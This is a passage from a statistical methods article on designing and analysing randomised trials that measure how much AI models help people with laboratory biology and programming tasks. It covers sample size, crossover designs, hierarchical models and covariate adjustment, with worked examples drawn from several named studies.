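Here each group has a full weight of one, so the variance is 4 × 4σ²/N = 16σ²/N. That is four times the variance of the main effect, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the same factor. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, the required sample quadruples again, to sixteen times the number needed for the main effect. A trial that needs 240 people to detect its main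 effect would need 960 to detect an interaction of the same size and 3,840 to detect one half as large.

With 240 people, the two-by-two design could reliably detect an interaction only if the model added, say, 10 points without training and 43 with it. The three-arm design does better because, if we assume that training in using models has no effect on people without one, the effect of training is a simple difference between two arms. The assumption seems reasonable for a few hours of practice in writing prompts, though it could be wrong if the course also taught people to break a laboratory problem into steps. At Active Site, everyone took the same four-hour course before randomisation, so the trial can't show whether the course helped.

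Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. If the model raises success from 5% to 10% among untrained people and from 10% to 20% among trained people, it doubles the rate in both groups, but the uplift is 5 percentage points in the first and 10 in the second. The registration should state which scale the team will use.

The same arithmetic applies to comparing uplift between kinds of participant. Hong and colleagues tested whether the effect of AI on cell culture depended on reasoning ability, biology experience or previous use of models, and found no clear evidence that it did. But their trial could have missed a large difference. If half the participants had used models before, the estimated difference in uplift between them and the other participants would have had a standard error of about 16 points and a 95% confidence interval extending about 30 points either side.

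Testing each arm separately can mislead, because similar effects can be significant in one arm and not in the other. In the Active Site trial, better nonverbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture in the control arm (odds ratio 1.95, P = 0.020) but not significantly in the AI arm (odds ratio 1.84, P = 0.075). The two odds ratios are almost the same, and the direct test for an interaction gave a P value of 0.90, so these results do not show that AI makes reasoning ability less important.

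### What another arm costs

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is in the same range as major biology benchmarks. In a post for METR, Luca Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million. He thinks a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, is a bigger obstacle than money.

His remark that adding another model is straightforward once people have been recruited holds for the budget but not for the statistics. Putting the extra model in the existing AI arm costs little, but the trial then gives no separate estimate of that model's effect. If the model gets its own arm and no more people are recruited, splitting the 153 participants into three arms of 51 raises the variance of each comparison by 50%.

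Adding an arm while keeping the original precision means recruiting another 77 people. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 for each of its 153 participants, but adding someone would cost less because most of the costs were fixed. If 60% of the total was fixed, each extra person would cost about $5,000 and the new arm about $380,000. If 80% was fixed, the arm would cost about $190,000. Either figure is far below the cost of a second trial, which would need its own controls.

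The team could instead spend that money on the original question by adding the 77 people to the two existing arms, which would reduce the variance of the main comparison by a third. Active Site's trial was already too small for its main outcome, so enlarging it would have been more useful than testing another model. High fixed costs are a reason to run one large trial instead of several small ones, but not a reason to divide that trial into many arms.

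### Changing the split as results come in

Response-adaptive allocation changes each new participant's chance of joining an arm according to the results so far. With two arms, the oldest version, Thompson sampling (1933), sets the chance of joining an arm equal to the current probability that the arm is better. Response-adaptive allocation appeals in medicine mainly because more patients get the better treatment. This matters little in an uplift trial, where finishing the task usually has no value to the participant. The method might still help a team quickly find the most helpful of several models.

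Response-adaptive allocation, which changes the split between arms as results come in, works only if results arrive before later participants join. It would not work in a trial like Active Site's, in which everyone started together, but it could suit a trial that uses a one-hour task at a computer.

When allocation adapts to results, early luck can send more participants to the worse arm. Robertson and colleagues simulated trials with 200 people and success rates of 25% and 35% in the two arms. Thompson sampling assigned over 20 more people to the worse arm than to the better one in about 14% of trials, compared with 7% for independent coin tosses. Four other adaptive methods did so in about 1% of trials or fewer. Thompson sampling also tends to have less power than equal allocation, whereas methods that aim for a calculated optimal ratio can match or slightly exceed equal allocation's power.

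Allocation rules that favour the more successful treatment can make the arms very unequal. A 1985 trial of a heart-lung machine for newborn babies used such a rule. Eleven babies received the machine and survived, and the only baby given conventional treatment died. If one of the twelve would have died on either treatment, a random 11-to-1 split would have assigned that baby to conventional treatment one time in twelve. Researchers in the field argued over the result for years, and another team ran a second trial with fixed randomisation.

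Drift is a more serious problem for uplift trials. Suppose that a model has no effect, but success rates rise from 20% in the first half of a trial to 40% in the second because staff have learned to explain the task better. The first 120 people split evenly. The AI arm gets lucky, so 90 of the next 120 join it. Its expected success rate is then

(60 × 20% + 90 × 40%) / 150 = 32%

while the control arm's is (60 × 20% + 30 × 40%) / 90, or 27%. The useless model appears to add 5 points simply because more of its users took part in the easier period. With a constant ratio, the change would have affected both arms equally.

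*Response adaptive designs for binary responses* (2017) warns that such trends are more likely in long studies, and *Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs* (2019) cites a review that found moderate trends were common in large cancer trials. Uplift trials have further sources of drift, since people who enrol later may have more experience with AI and the provider may update the model.

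The 2019 paper's remedy is to divide participants into blocks and change the ratio only between blocks. Comparing people only within their own block then removes the false uplift in the example, because both arms have a 20% success rate in the first half and 40% in the second. Another remedy is to rerun the allocation rule thousands of times, keeping everyone's outcome fixed, and count how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the observed one. Robertson and colleagues note that this protects against unknown trends but can reduce power. A team that chose the adaptive method for its efficiency may therefore lose that advantage.

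## Deciding how many tasks each participant does

A team that can't recruit more novices can still ask each one to do more tasks. This makes the comparison between the arms more precise, but by less than the same number of extra results from new participants would, because results from the same person tend to be alike.

### Why 500 answers are not 500 observations

Suppose ten people answer 50 questions each, five of them with a model and five without. The data file has 500 rows, but the researchers randomised only ten people. If one person in the AI arm happens to read scientific papers easily, she will do better on all 50 of her questions, and a single random assignment put all 50 answers in that arm.

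Each score has two parts: the person's general level and whatever is particular to that answer. Let σ² be the variance of a single score. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of that variance that comes from differences in people's general level, so the two parts have variances of ρσ² and (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging m scores from one person leaves her general level as it is and divides the variance of the other part by m:

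variance of a person's average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

The table uses an intraclass correlation of 0.3 and an uplift of half the standard deviation of a single score.

| Tasks per person | Variance compared with one task | People needed per arm | Results to collect per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69 | 69 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 45 | 90 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 31 | 155 |
| 20 | 0.335 | 23 | 460 |
| 50 | 0.314 | 22 | 1,100 |

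Five tasks cut the variance by more than half, but the next fifteen reduce it only a little further, and adding more tasks can never bring it below 0.3. That 0.3 is variation between people, which only more participants can reduce.

The 500 answers are therefore worth about as much as 32 answers from 32 different people. The ratio between the two numbers is the design effect, which equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, or 15.7 here. An analysis that treated all 500 rows as independent would report a standard error about a quarter of its true size. With a one-sided 5% test, it would declare uplift from a useless model about a third of the time. The simplest way to avoid this is to average each person's scores and compare the ten averages. (The same arithmetic applies to groups of participants who share a room.)

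The intraclass correlation depends on the tasks, so a team should estimate it from a pilot. If it were 0.05, the same 500 answers would be worth about 145 independent ones.

Cost also limits how many tasks are worth adding. If recruiting and training a person costs c_person and each task costs c_task, the most precise trial for a given budget has

m = √[(c_person / c_task) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

When a person costs four times as much as a task and ρ is 0.3, the formula gives about three tasks per person. It gives one or two in a laboratory trial where each task takes weeks of supervised bench time. Active Site needed more because its primary outcome required success at three tasks.

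### When the tasks are themselves a sample

The Active Site trial's conclusion concerns its three core tasks, which are fixed, so the researchers don't need to ask what would have happened with others. By contrast, a benchmark's 60 virology questions stand in for virology troubleshooting in general, and a different 60 would have given a somewhat different result.

If both arms attempt the same tasks, differences in difficulty cancel out, since a hard task is hard for everyone. Differences in *uplift* don't cancel. Let τ be the standard deviation of the uplift from task to task, and suppose that n people per arm each do the same q tasks. For a claim about the whole domain,

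variance of the estimated uplift = 2σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/q] / n + τ²/q

Here σ² is the variance among people attempting the same task. Recruiting more people shrinks only the first term. The psychologists Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny drew attention to this problem in experiments where a sample of people see a sample of faces or words.

Suppose a model adds 12 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between tasks. With four tasks, this variation alone gives a standard error of 7.5 points. A one-sided 5% test would then have at most 48% power, even with a million participants. With 25 tasks, that standard error falls to 3 points and the maximum power rises to 99%.

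A standard deviation of 15 points may be too low, because the effect of models can vary widely between tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that models added 31 points on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and 23 on the Virology Capabilities Test. On one coding task involving gene fragments, the score rose from 0.167 to 0.778, while on another, everyone in both groups scored zero. On the long virology design problem, people with models scored about 5 points lower.

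A team can test more tasks without giving any participant more to do. It can draw each person's four tasks from a pool of 40, rather than giving everyone the same four, and have equal numbers of people attempt each task with and without the model. In the example, this cuts the standard error due to the choice of tasks from 7.5 points to 2.4. It also adds some noise, because some participants get harder tasks than others, but the analysis can remove most of it by comparing people on the same task.

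The formula assumes that the tasks are a random draw from the domain, and they almost never are. Researchers write the questions they can think of and keep those with clear answers. A wide confidence interval doesn't correct for this selection. The team should state in its registration whether its claim covers only the listed tasks or a wider domain, because a trial with enough people to support the narrower claim can easily have too few tasks to support the broader one.

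### Letting each person work under both conditions

In a crossover design, each person does some tasks with the model and some without. Her general level affects both sets of scores equally, so it drops out when the researchers subtract one average from the other. If she does m tasks, half under each condition, and N people take part in total, then

variance with both conditions = 4σ²(1 − ρ)/m / N

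variance with one condition each = 4σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] / N

With four tasks per person and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the variance of the estimated uplift is 2.7 times as large when each person works under one condition as when each works under both. Detecting an uplift of 0.5σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, takes 66 people if each works under one condition, but only 24 if each works under both. These figures assume that the model helps everyone equally. If the uplift varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.3σ, the design in which each person works under both conditions needs 28 people.

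Such a large saving is not enough to decide the design, because people remember what they learned in earlier tasks. In a drug trial, doctors can wait for the first drug to leave the body before giving the second. But a novice who has learned from a model how to read a sequence file still knows it the next day, when she has only a search engine. This carry-over makes results in the control condition better than they would be for someone who had never used the model.

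Suppose the true uplift is 20 points, and participants who have used the model keep half of it when they later work without the model. Half the participants do two tasks with the model and then two without, and the other half do the reverse. The measured uplift is 10 points for those who start with the model and 20 for those who finish with it, so the trial's overall estimate is 15. Switching conditions after every task makes the bias worse. In a long series, almost every task without the model comes after one with it, so the estimate is close to 10.

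Recruiting more people doesn't remove this bias, which is dangerous in a misuse trial because it makes the model look safer than it is. Researchers can look for carry-over by checking whether people who started with the model did better over the whole series. But this check compares different people, so it loses the crossover's advantage of comparing each person with themselves. In the trial of 24, the standard error would be 0.17σ for the uplift and 0.56σ for the carry-over. The second figure is larger than the uplift the trial was designed to detect, so finding no carry-over would be very weak evidence that there was none.

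Carry-over can also exaggerate uplift. People who have grown used to a model may make less effort when they lose it, or may never learn to search well on their own.

Practice and fatigue are easier to deal with. If each task raises people's scores on the next by 3 points, and everyone alternates, starting without the model, then each task with the model comes one step after its counterpart without it, and the uplift looks 3 points too large. Fatigue has the opposite effect. Either bias cancels if half the participants start with the model and half without, or if each person follows an order such as with, without, without, with, as long as the change from task to task is steady. Researchers should choose each person's order at random from those that keep this balance, so that neither staff nor participants can match easy tasks to one condition.

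When participants are novices, it is usually worth recruiting more people so that each is assigned to only one condition. A crossover suits short tasks where participants learn little from one that helps with another, or people who already know the work well.

### The Scale and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues used both designs. They randomly assigned 47 participants, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, to work with or without models on coding and design tasks, typically one each. The other ten participants had mostly studied subjects such as English, psychology and film. Over two months, they worked through 206 questions from six benchmarks, alternating between working with and without models in a fixed order. A summary by Scale Labs, which ran the study with the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes only a control group and a treatment group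 and doesn't mention that ten people were in both.

The headline odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) combines all eight benchmarks. The interval's reliability depends on which observations the analysis treats as independent. The published allocation assigns one or two people to each of the 206 questions, or about 39 answers per person. Participants also recorded a best guess every 30 minutes, and counting those guesses separately would add even more rows of data without adding any people.

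Zhang and colleagues describe a suitable analysis for qualities of the written answers, such as length and tone. Their main model has a term for each participant and one for each question, and it can let the effect of AI vary between people. For accuracy, they say only that they adjusted for variability, so readers can't tell whether the interval allows for differences in how much the models helped each person.

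In a crossover, it matters most to allow for differences in uplift between people, because ignoring them makes the interval too narrow. Ignoring differences in people's general level does little harm, since those differences cancel and leaving them in the error term tends to make the interval too wide. If the uplift had a standard deviation of 10 points between people, ten participants would leave a standard error of about 3 points, however many questions they answered. A gain of 12 points could still be distinguished from zero, but its size would be much less certain.

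A smaller concern is that the fixed order let participants foresee which condition came next when they picked each task from a shared sheet. They could do little to exploit this, because they had to work on whichever benchmark had the fewest completed tasks.

Carry-over could have raised or lowered the measured uplift. About 77% of participants with models asked them for explanations, and one wrote after a molecular biology question that their understanding had progressed a little. That learning would help on later questions without a model and so shrink the measured uplift, though 81% also asked for direct answers, which teach less. Most of those doing the written questions were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for accuracy, and they could stop once they judged that they were making no progress. Someone who had used a model on the previous question might well have given up sooner without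 one, which would increase the measured uplift.

The direction of the result is still hard to doubt. The models helped on seven of the eight benchmarks. On one of those seven, a set of coding tasks, each person was assigned to a single condition, so carry-over can't explain the gain there. But the study covers many questions with few people. Results from ten people on six benchmarks are weak evidence for a claim about novices in general, and the release of a new model halfway through the study complicates that claim further.

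### Experienced programmers and their own tasks

METR's trial with programmers is a case where it makes more sense for each participant to work under both conditions. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks from their project and forecast how long each would take. The researchers then randomised each task, by a simulated coin flip, to allow or forbid AI. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, taking about two hours on each.

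Randomising the 16 developers into two arms of eight, instead of randomising each developer's tasks, would have been close to useless. If the intraclass correlation were 0.3, with about 15 tasks per developer, the variance of the estimated effect would have been 7.4 times as large. The published 95% interval for the change in completion time runs from 2% to 39% longer. Under the same assumption, randomising developers would have widened it to roughly 22% shorter to 81% longer.

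Carry-over is also less of a concern here than with novices. A developer with 1,500 contributions to a project has little to learn about it from a model. She might still get better at using the tools, but Becker and colleagues found no clear learning effect over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, the AI code editor that most developers in the trial used. Task order was less well controlled. Developers chose it after learning which tasks allowed AI, so they could have left one kind for the end of the day, when they were tired. Becker and colleagues list this among the factors whose effect is unclear.

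The design worked less well the second time. In August 2025, METR began a new study with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together supplied more than 800 tasks. By then, many developers disliked working without AI, and between 30% and 50% told the researchers that they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them unaided. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

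If a task is withheld before randomisation, the comparison is still valid for the remaining tasks, but those are the ones where AI helps least. Abandoning a task after randomisation is worse because the finished tasks in the two groups are no longer comparable. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Others worked on a second task while an AI agent ran, so the time they reported for one task depended on what else they were doing.

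The estimated reduction in time was 18% for the returning developers (95% interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR considers these estimates a likely lower bound on the benefit and only weak evidence of its size.

Randomising developers rather than tasks would stop people from withholding particular tasks. But METR expects that this would reduce power and put off even more of the keenest AI users, who would risk losing the tools altogether. Its other options include paying more for a shorter, more intensive experiment and setting the tasks itself. In uplift trials with novices, researchers nearly always set the tasks, so participants can't withhold any, though those who dislike their assigned condition can still drop out.

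### Combining tasks with a hierarchical model

The 153 people in the Active Site trial each had five tasks, which makes 765 results, but successes were rare on most tasks, so analysing each task separately gives wide intervals. Pooling all the results gives a narrower interval, but it assumes that the AI model helps equally with every task. A hierarchical model is a compromise that assumes the effects on different tasks vary around a common average, and estimates both the average and the variation. It can also include a term for each participant's ability, so that five results from one person don't count as results from five people.

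Each task's estimate then moves towards the average, and an imprecise estimate moves further:

combined estimate = w × the task's own estimate + (1 − w) × the average

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the effect across tasks and SE is the standard error of the task's own estimate, both in log odds. A simplified calculation with the trial's results leaves out the pipetting warm-up and differences in ability, and assumes a τ of 0.3. It gives an average odds ratio of about 1.4 across the four tasks. Pooling changes the odds ratio for cell culture from 1.79 to 1.57, and for molecular cloning, where the AI arm did slightly worse, from 0.82 to 1.18.

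The cloning estimate changes from harm to benefit only because the models seemed to help with other tasks. This is reasonable if cloning resembles those tasks, since an estimate based on 26 successes could easily fall on the wrong side of 1 by chance, but less so if the models were particularly weak at cloning. The many wrong sequences and reagents in the participants' transcripts suggest that they were.

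Hong and colleagues fitted four models to the five tasks and chose the one that best predicted results left out of the fitting, a hierarchical model with a term for each participant. For a typical task of this kind, including tasks not in the trial, they estimated a risk ratio of 1.42. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model and its starting assumptions are right. Under this model, the probability of some benefit is about 86%.

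By coincidence, that interval has the same upper end, to two decimal places, as the confidence interval for the trial's main result, which runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The main result concerns completing all three core tasks and is based on nine successes, while the pooled figure concerns one typical task and uses all 765 results.

The same model also gave a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. On a ratio scale, that interval is about half as wide as the one from the main analysis. The estimate is also in the direction of a benefit, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The extra precision comes from the assumption that success on one task is informative about the others, not from more people completing the sequence.

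The team devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison. All four statistical models gave broadly similar pooled averages, but they differed more on individual tasks. The estimate for a task outside the trial is also less certain than its interval suggests. Five tasks are too few to show much about how uplift varies from task to task, so the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumptions, and the researchers chose the five to represent one workflow, not to sample laboratory work. A team that wants a result for laboratory tasks in general would need more tasks, probably shorter ones, and should register the hierarchical model before the trial begins.

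## Using baseline measurements to reduce variance

The hierarchical model in the Active Site trial estimated each participant's ability from their results during the trial. A team can also measure ability before randomisation. Such a measurement is called a baseline covariate, and using it to estimate the effect more precisely is called covariate adjustment. The AI model can't have influenced a baseline covariate, so adjusting for it removes noise without removing any of the effect.

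### What to measure

A baseline measurement reduces variance only to the extent that it predicts the outcome, and the best predictor is usually an earlier result on the same task. *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data* (Lin, 2013) cites a review of eight social experiments. In those experiments, baseline covariates explained more than 30% of the variation in outcomes only when they included an earlier measurement of the outcome, and then only for school test scores and medical costs.

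Novices have no earlier results to use as a baseline, and a test that nearly all of them fail does not predict their results in the trial. The team therefore needs a short task that draws on similar skills but that some novices can already do, such as finding the mistakes in an unfamiliar set of written instructions. One short task is a noisy measurement, so averaging several improves the prediction. If two tasks of the same kind have an intraclass correlation of 0.3, a single task before the trial correlates with the outcome at 0.3, and the average of five correlates at 0.45. Adding more tasks cannot raise the correlation above 0.55.

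Other obvious candidates for baseline measurement are general reasoning, knowledge of the field and experience with AI. In the Active Site trial, only general reasoning predicted success at cell culture. With both arms combined, Hong and colleagues report odds ratios per standard deviation of 1.91 for nonverbal reasoning, 1.02 for biology experience and 1.05 for self-reported experience with AI.

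Biology experience may have predicted so little because the trial admitted only people with almost none. It could be a strong predictor in a trial that recruits both first-year students and graduates. Skill with AI models may predict success mainly in the AI arm, and a practical exercise would probably measure it better than a questionnaire.

### How much a predictor saves

Let Y be a participant's outcome, X her score before the trial, and X̄ the average score of all participants. The researchers subtract the part of the outcome that the score predicts:

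adjusted outcome = Y − b(X − X̄)

Random assignment gives both arms the same average X, apart from chance, so the difference between the arms still estimates the same effect. The variance of the adjusted outcome is

σ_Y² − 2b × cov(X, Y) + b²σ_X²

where cov(X, Y) is the covariance of score and outcome. This is smallest when b = cov(X, Y)/σ_X², the slope of the ordinary regression line. Putting that slope in gives

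σ_Y² − cov(X, Y)²/σ_X² = σ_Y²(1 − R²)

Here R² is the squared correlation between score and outcome. With several covariates, it is the share of the outcome's variance that they predict together. The required sample is proportional to the variance, so adjustment multiplies the sample by 1 − R². A correlation of 0.5 gives an R² of 0.25, which reduces the 75 people per arm in the Active Site plan to 57 (56.25 rounded up).

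| Correlation with the outcome | R² | People per arm instead of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 72 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 57 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 39 |

At a marginal cost of $5,000 per participant, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the required sample by 36 people and save about $180,000, far more than an hour of testing costs. A correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by only six people. Covariates that don't predict the outcome slightly reduce precision, because the regression has to estimate a slope for each of them. Ten such covariates in a trial of 150 people raise the variance by about 7%.

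### Stratified randomisation and matched pairs

The team can use baseline scores when it assigns people to arms. In stratified randomisation, it sorts participants into groups, or strata, and randomly assigns half of each group to each arm. If people join over time, it assigns them in small blocks, for example two of every four to each arm, so that the arms stay balanced.

Suppose a trial has 80 novices. The 40 who did well on a pre-trial test have a 60% chance of success, the other 40 have a 20% chance, and the AI model makes no difference to anyone. If the team assigns 40 people to each arm at random without using the test results, one arm or the other gets 25 or more of the strong novices about 4% of the time. With a split of 25 to 15, the expected success rates are 45% and 35%, a gap of 10 points due only to the assignment. Stratifying on the test results prevents this imbalance and lowers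 the standard error of the estimated difference between arms from 11.0 points to 10.0.

Grouping participants into a few strata by baseline score gives most of the benefit of full adjustment. If the score is normally distributed and linearly related to the outcome, splitting at the median captures 64% of the R², and splitting into four equal groups captures 86%. With a correlation of 0.5, the required sample falls from 75 people per arm to 64 with two strata and 59 with four, compared with 57 with full adjustment.

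Matched pairing is stratification with two people in each stratum, the smallest possible number. The team ranks participants by predicted performance, pairs neighbours in the ranking, and randomly assigns one member of each pair to the treatment group and the other to the control group. If paired participants have identical predicted scores, the variance is again multiplied by 1 − R², so pairing is no better than linear regression when predicted scores and outcomes are linearly related. Pairing does better when the relationship is curved, because it doesn't assume a straight line.

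If the analysis excludes people who drop out, a pair is lost when either member leaves, so a 16% dropout rate removes 29% of pairs. An intention-to-treat analysis that counts dropouts as failures avoids this loss. Pairing also requires the team to enrol and test everyone before assigning anyone, which would have been possible in a single-batch trial like Active Site's.

### Regression adjustment and Freedman's critique

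Researchers can also adjust for baseline scores in the analysis, without changing how they assign participants. They usually regress the outcome on the trial arm and the baseline score, with the same baseline slope in every arm. Freedman challenged this practice in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments* (2008) and in a companion paper the same year. Random assignment doesn't guarantee that the outcome has a straight-line relation to the baseline score or that the treatment helps everyone equally. He showed that without those assumptions, adjustment can make the estimate less precise, the conventional standard error can be wrong, and the estimate has some bias in small samples.

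Lin replied that in large enough samples these problems are minor or easy to fix. He compares adjustment to estimating the average area of a plant's leaves. Measuring area is slow but weighing is quick, so a researcher weighs every leaf and measures the area of only a few. If the measured leaves are lighter than average, she raises her estimate. In a trial, the AI arm is a sample that reveals how people do with the model, and the baseline scores of all participants show whether that sample is stronger or weaker than the whole group. The same holds for the control arm, which needs its own slope:

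estimated effect = [Ȳ_A + b_A(X̄ − X̄_A)] − [Ȳ_C + b_C(X̄ − X̄_C)]

The subscripts A and C stand for the AI and control arms. A single regression gives the same answer if it includes the arm, the score minus its overall average, and the product of the two (the treatment-by-covariate term). With this term, adjustment can't reduce precision in a large sample, even if the true relation is curved.

The two slopes will differ if the AI model mostly helps weaker participants, since baseline ability then matters less in the AI arm. With two equal arms, a common slope still works, because it adjusts one arm too little and the other too much by the same amount. With unequal arms, these errors no longer cancel. Lin simulated an experiment with 1,000 people, three quarters of them in one arm, and a covariate chosen as a difficult case. The standard error was 0.093 without adjustment, 0.171 with a common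 slope and 0.080 with separate slopes. A common slope can also reduce precision in a balanced trial with more than two arms, so a trial that compares several models should use separate slopes. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments*, a 2024 survey, presents Lin's use of separate slopes as resolving this part of the critique.

Lin recommends calculating the standard error with the Huber–White or "sandwich" formula, which doesn't require the regression model to be true. The formula tends to underestimate the standard error in small samples, but corrected versions exist. He tested the method on data from 157 male students in a Canadian experiment that offered cash awards for good grades. Adjusting for high-school grades lowered the standard error from 0.158 to 0.146 grade points, about the same reduction as adding 17% more students would give.

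### CUPED and prognostic scores

Technology companies call the simplest form of this adjustment CUPED, short for "controlled-experiment using pre-experiment data". In *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, Deng, Xu and colleagues subtract the part of each user's outcome that her behaviour before the experiment predicts, as in the derivation above. This cut the variance by about 50% on Microsoft's search engine Bing, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7.

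CUPED should reduce variance much less in an uplift trial with novices than it did at Bing, because Bing had records of the same people doing the same thing, while a novice has no record of growing cells. CUPED is better suited to trials with experienced workers. In METR's trial, for example, the programmers' own forecasts of how long each task would take can serve as the baseline measurement.

A prognostic score combines many baseline measurements into one prediction. The team fits a model to data from people in an earlier trial who worked without AI, and uses it to predict how each new participant would do without AI. The new trial then adjusts for that single prediction, so it estimates one slope instead of one for each measurement. CUPAC works in a similar way. *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data* (Lin and Crespo, 2026) lists it alongside CUPED as an existing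 technique.

If the earlier trial differed from the new one, the score predicts outcomes less well and reduces the required sample size by less, but it doesn't bias the comparison. The 42 Active Site controls who succeeded at cell culture are enough to fit a rough model of that outcome with a few predictors, but the five who completed the whole sequence are too few to fit a useful model of completion.

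### Yes-or-no outcomes

For a yes-or-no outcome, researchers often put the arm and the baseline covariates into a logistic regression and report the odds ratio for the arm. This changes the quantity they estimate. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021) gives an example with deaths, which works equally well with successes:

| | Success with the model | Success without it | Odds ratio | Risk difference |
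|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong novices | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 | 40 points |
| Weak novices | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 | 40 points |
| Everyone | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 5.4 | 40 points |

The odds ratio is 9 within each group but 5.4 overall, even though the arms are perfectly balanced. Both figures are correct, because the first compares people of the same ability and the second compares the two arms as a whole. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility, and *Covariate adjustment and estimation of difference in proportions in randomized clinical trials* (2023) points out that differences and ratios of success rates don't have this problem. A rise in the odds ratio after adjustment therefore doesn't show that chance had made the uplift look smaller, and readers can't compare an adjusted odds ratio from one trial with an unadjusted one from another.

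Standardisation, also called g-computation, uses the logistic regression but returns to the risk difference. Lee, Ocampo and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Variance Estimation for Covariate Adjustment with Binary Outcomes*, describe the steps:

1. Fit a logistic regression of success on the arm and the baseline covariates.
2. Use it to predict every participant's chance of success with the AI model, whichever arm she was in.
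3. Predict every participant's chance of success without it.
4. Average each set of predictions over all participants and subtract.

Suppose chance puts 12 strong and 8 weak novices in the AI arm, and 8 strong and 12 weak in the control arm. With the success rates in the table, the expected raw rates are 74% and 26%, a difference of 48 points. Standardisation predicts success rates with and without AI for all 40 people, half of whom are strong. This gives 70% and 30%, which is the correct difference of 40 points. As a randomised trial gets larger, the standardised estimate converges on the true risk difference even if the logistic regression has the wrong form.

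Adjusting for baseline measurements gains little when success is rare, because even knowing each person's exact chance of success would leave most of the variance in outcomes unexplained. If half the participants have a 25% chance and half have a 75% chance, knowing which group each person is in gives an R² of 25%. If the chances are instead zero and 13.2%, for an average of 6.6%, the R² is only 7%. The same limit applies to the calculation with 75 people per arm, whose outcome was end-to-end success. For a baseline test to have a correlation of 0.5 with an outcome like that, each extra standard deviation on the test would have to multiply the odds of success by about four.

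Rare successes also make the standard error unreliable. Lee and colleagues simulated trials with 250 people, six covariates, a 2.5% success rate and no true effect. A typical trial had about six successes, but the regression estimated eight coefficients. Adjustment did not improve precision, and two common formulas for the standard error produced false positives about 12% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the unadjusted analysis. The regression fit chance features of the data, so the remaining errors looked smaller than they were.

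Lee and colleagues propose predicting each person's outcome from a regression fitted without that person's data, which brought the rate down to 5.5%. In trials with 50 people and a 25% success rate, the common formulas did even worse, at 17% to 18%, while theirs gave 6.9%. However, adjustment did reduce the variance in those trials, by about 12%. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) likewise notes that versions of standardisation differ mainly in how they calculate the standard error. A registration should therefore name the formula as well as the method.

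### What adjustment could have gained in the Active Site trial

Active Site stratified its randomisation only by session, for logistical reasons. Nonverbal reasoning would have been more useful, because it was associated with cell culture outcomes in the control arm (odds ratio 1.95, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.44).

The team couldn't have used those scores, because only 127 participants took the reasoning test, and they did so at the end of the study. Even the surveys that Hong and colleagues label "baseline" date from the fifth session, after people had begun working in their arms. The scores are still useful for estimating how much a test before randomisation might have reduced variance.

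An odds ratio of 1.95 at a base rate of 55% corresponds to an R² of about 9%. The relation was slightly weaker in the AI arm, so adjustment would have reduced the variance of the cell-culture comparison by about 8%. Its standard error would have fallen from 7.8 points to 7.5, as if the trial had recruited 13 more people. These estimates are rough, because the interval for the odds ratio is compatible with an R² from under 1% to about 23%.

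The gain for end-to-end success would have been negligible. With the same odds ratio and a base rate of 6.6%, the R² falls to about 3%, so adjustment would reduce the 349 people per arm needed to detect a doubling by only about a dozen. Nine successes are also too few to support a regression with several covariates, and the standard exact tests for such small counts don't use covariates. A longer trial or easier tasks would have produced more successes and improved the main result far more than any baseline test.

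### Errors in using baseline measurements

The most damaging error is adjusting for something that happened after assignment. Hong and colleagues recorded YouTube searches, tokens used and images uploaded. Using searches to compare people who put in similar effort would bias the estimate, because access to a model changes how much people search. Suppose diligent people have a 60% chance of success and make ten searches a day, while the others have a 20% chance and make five. The model doesn't change anyone's chance of success, but it replaces five searches for everyone who has it. Among people who made five searches, those in the AI arm are the diligent ones and those in the control arm are the others, so the model appears to raise the success rate by 40 percentage points. Adjustment can also hide real uplift. If a model helps by getting people to make more attempts, comparing people with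 the same number of attempts removes that benefit from the estimate.

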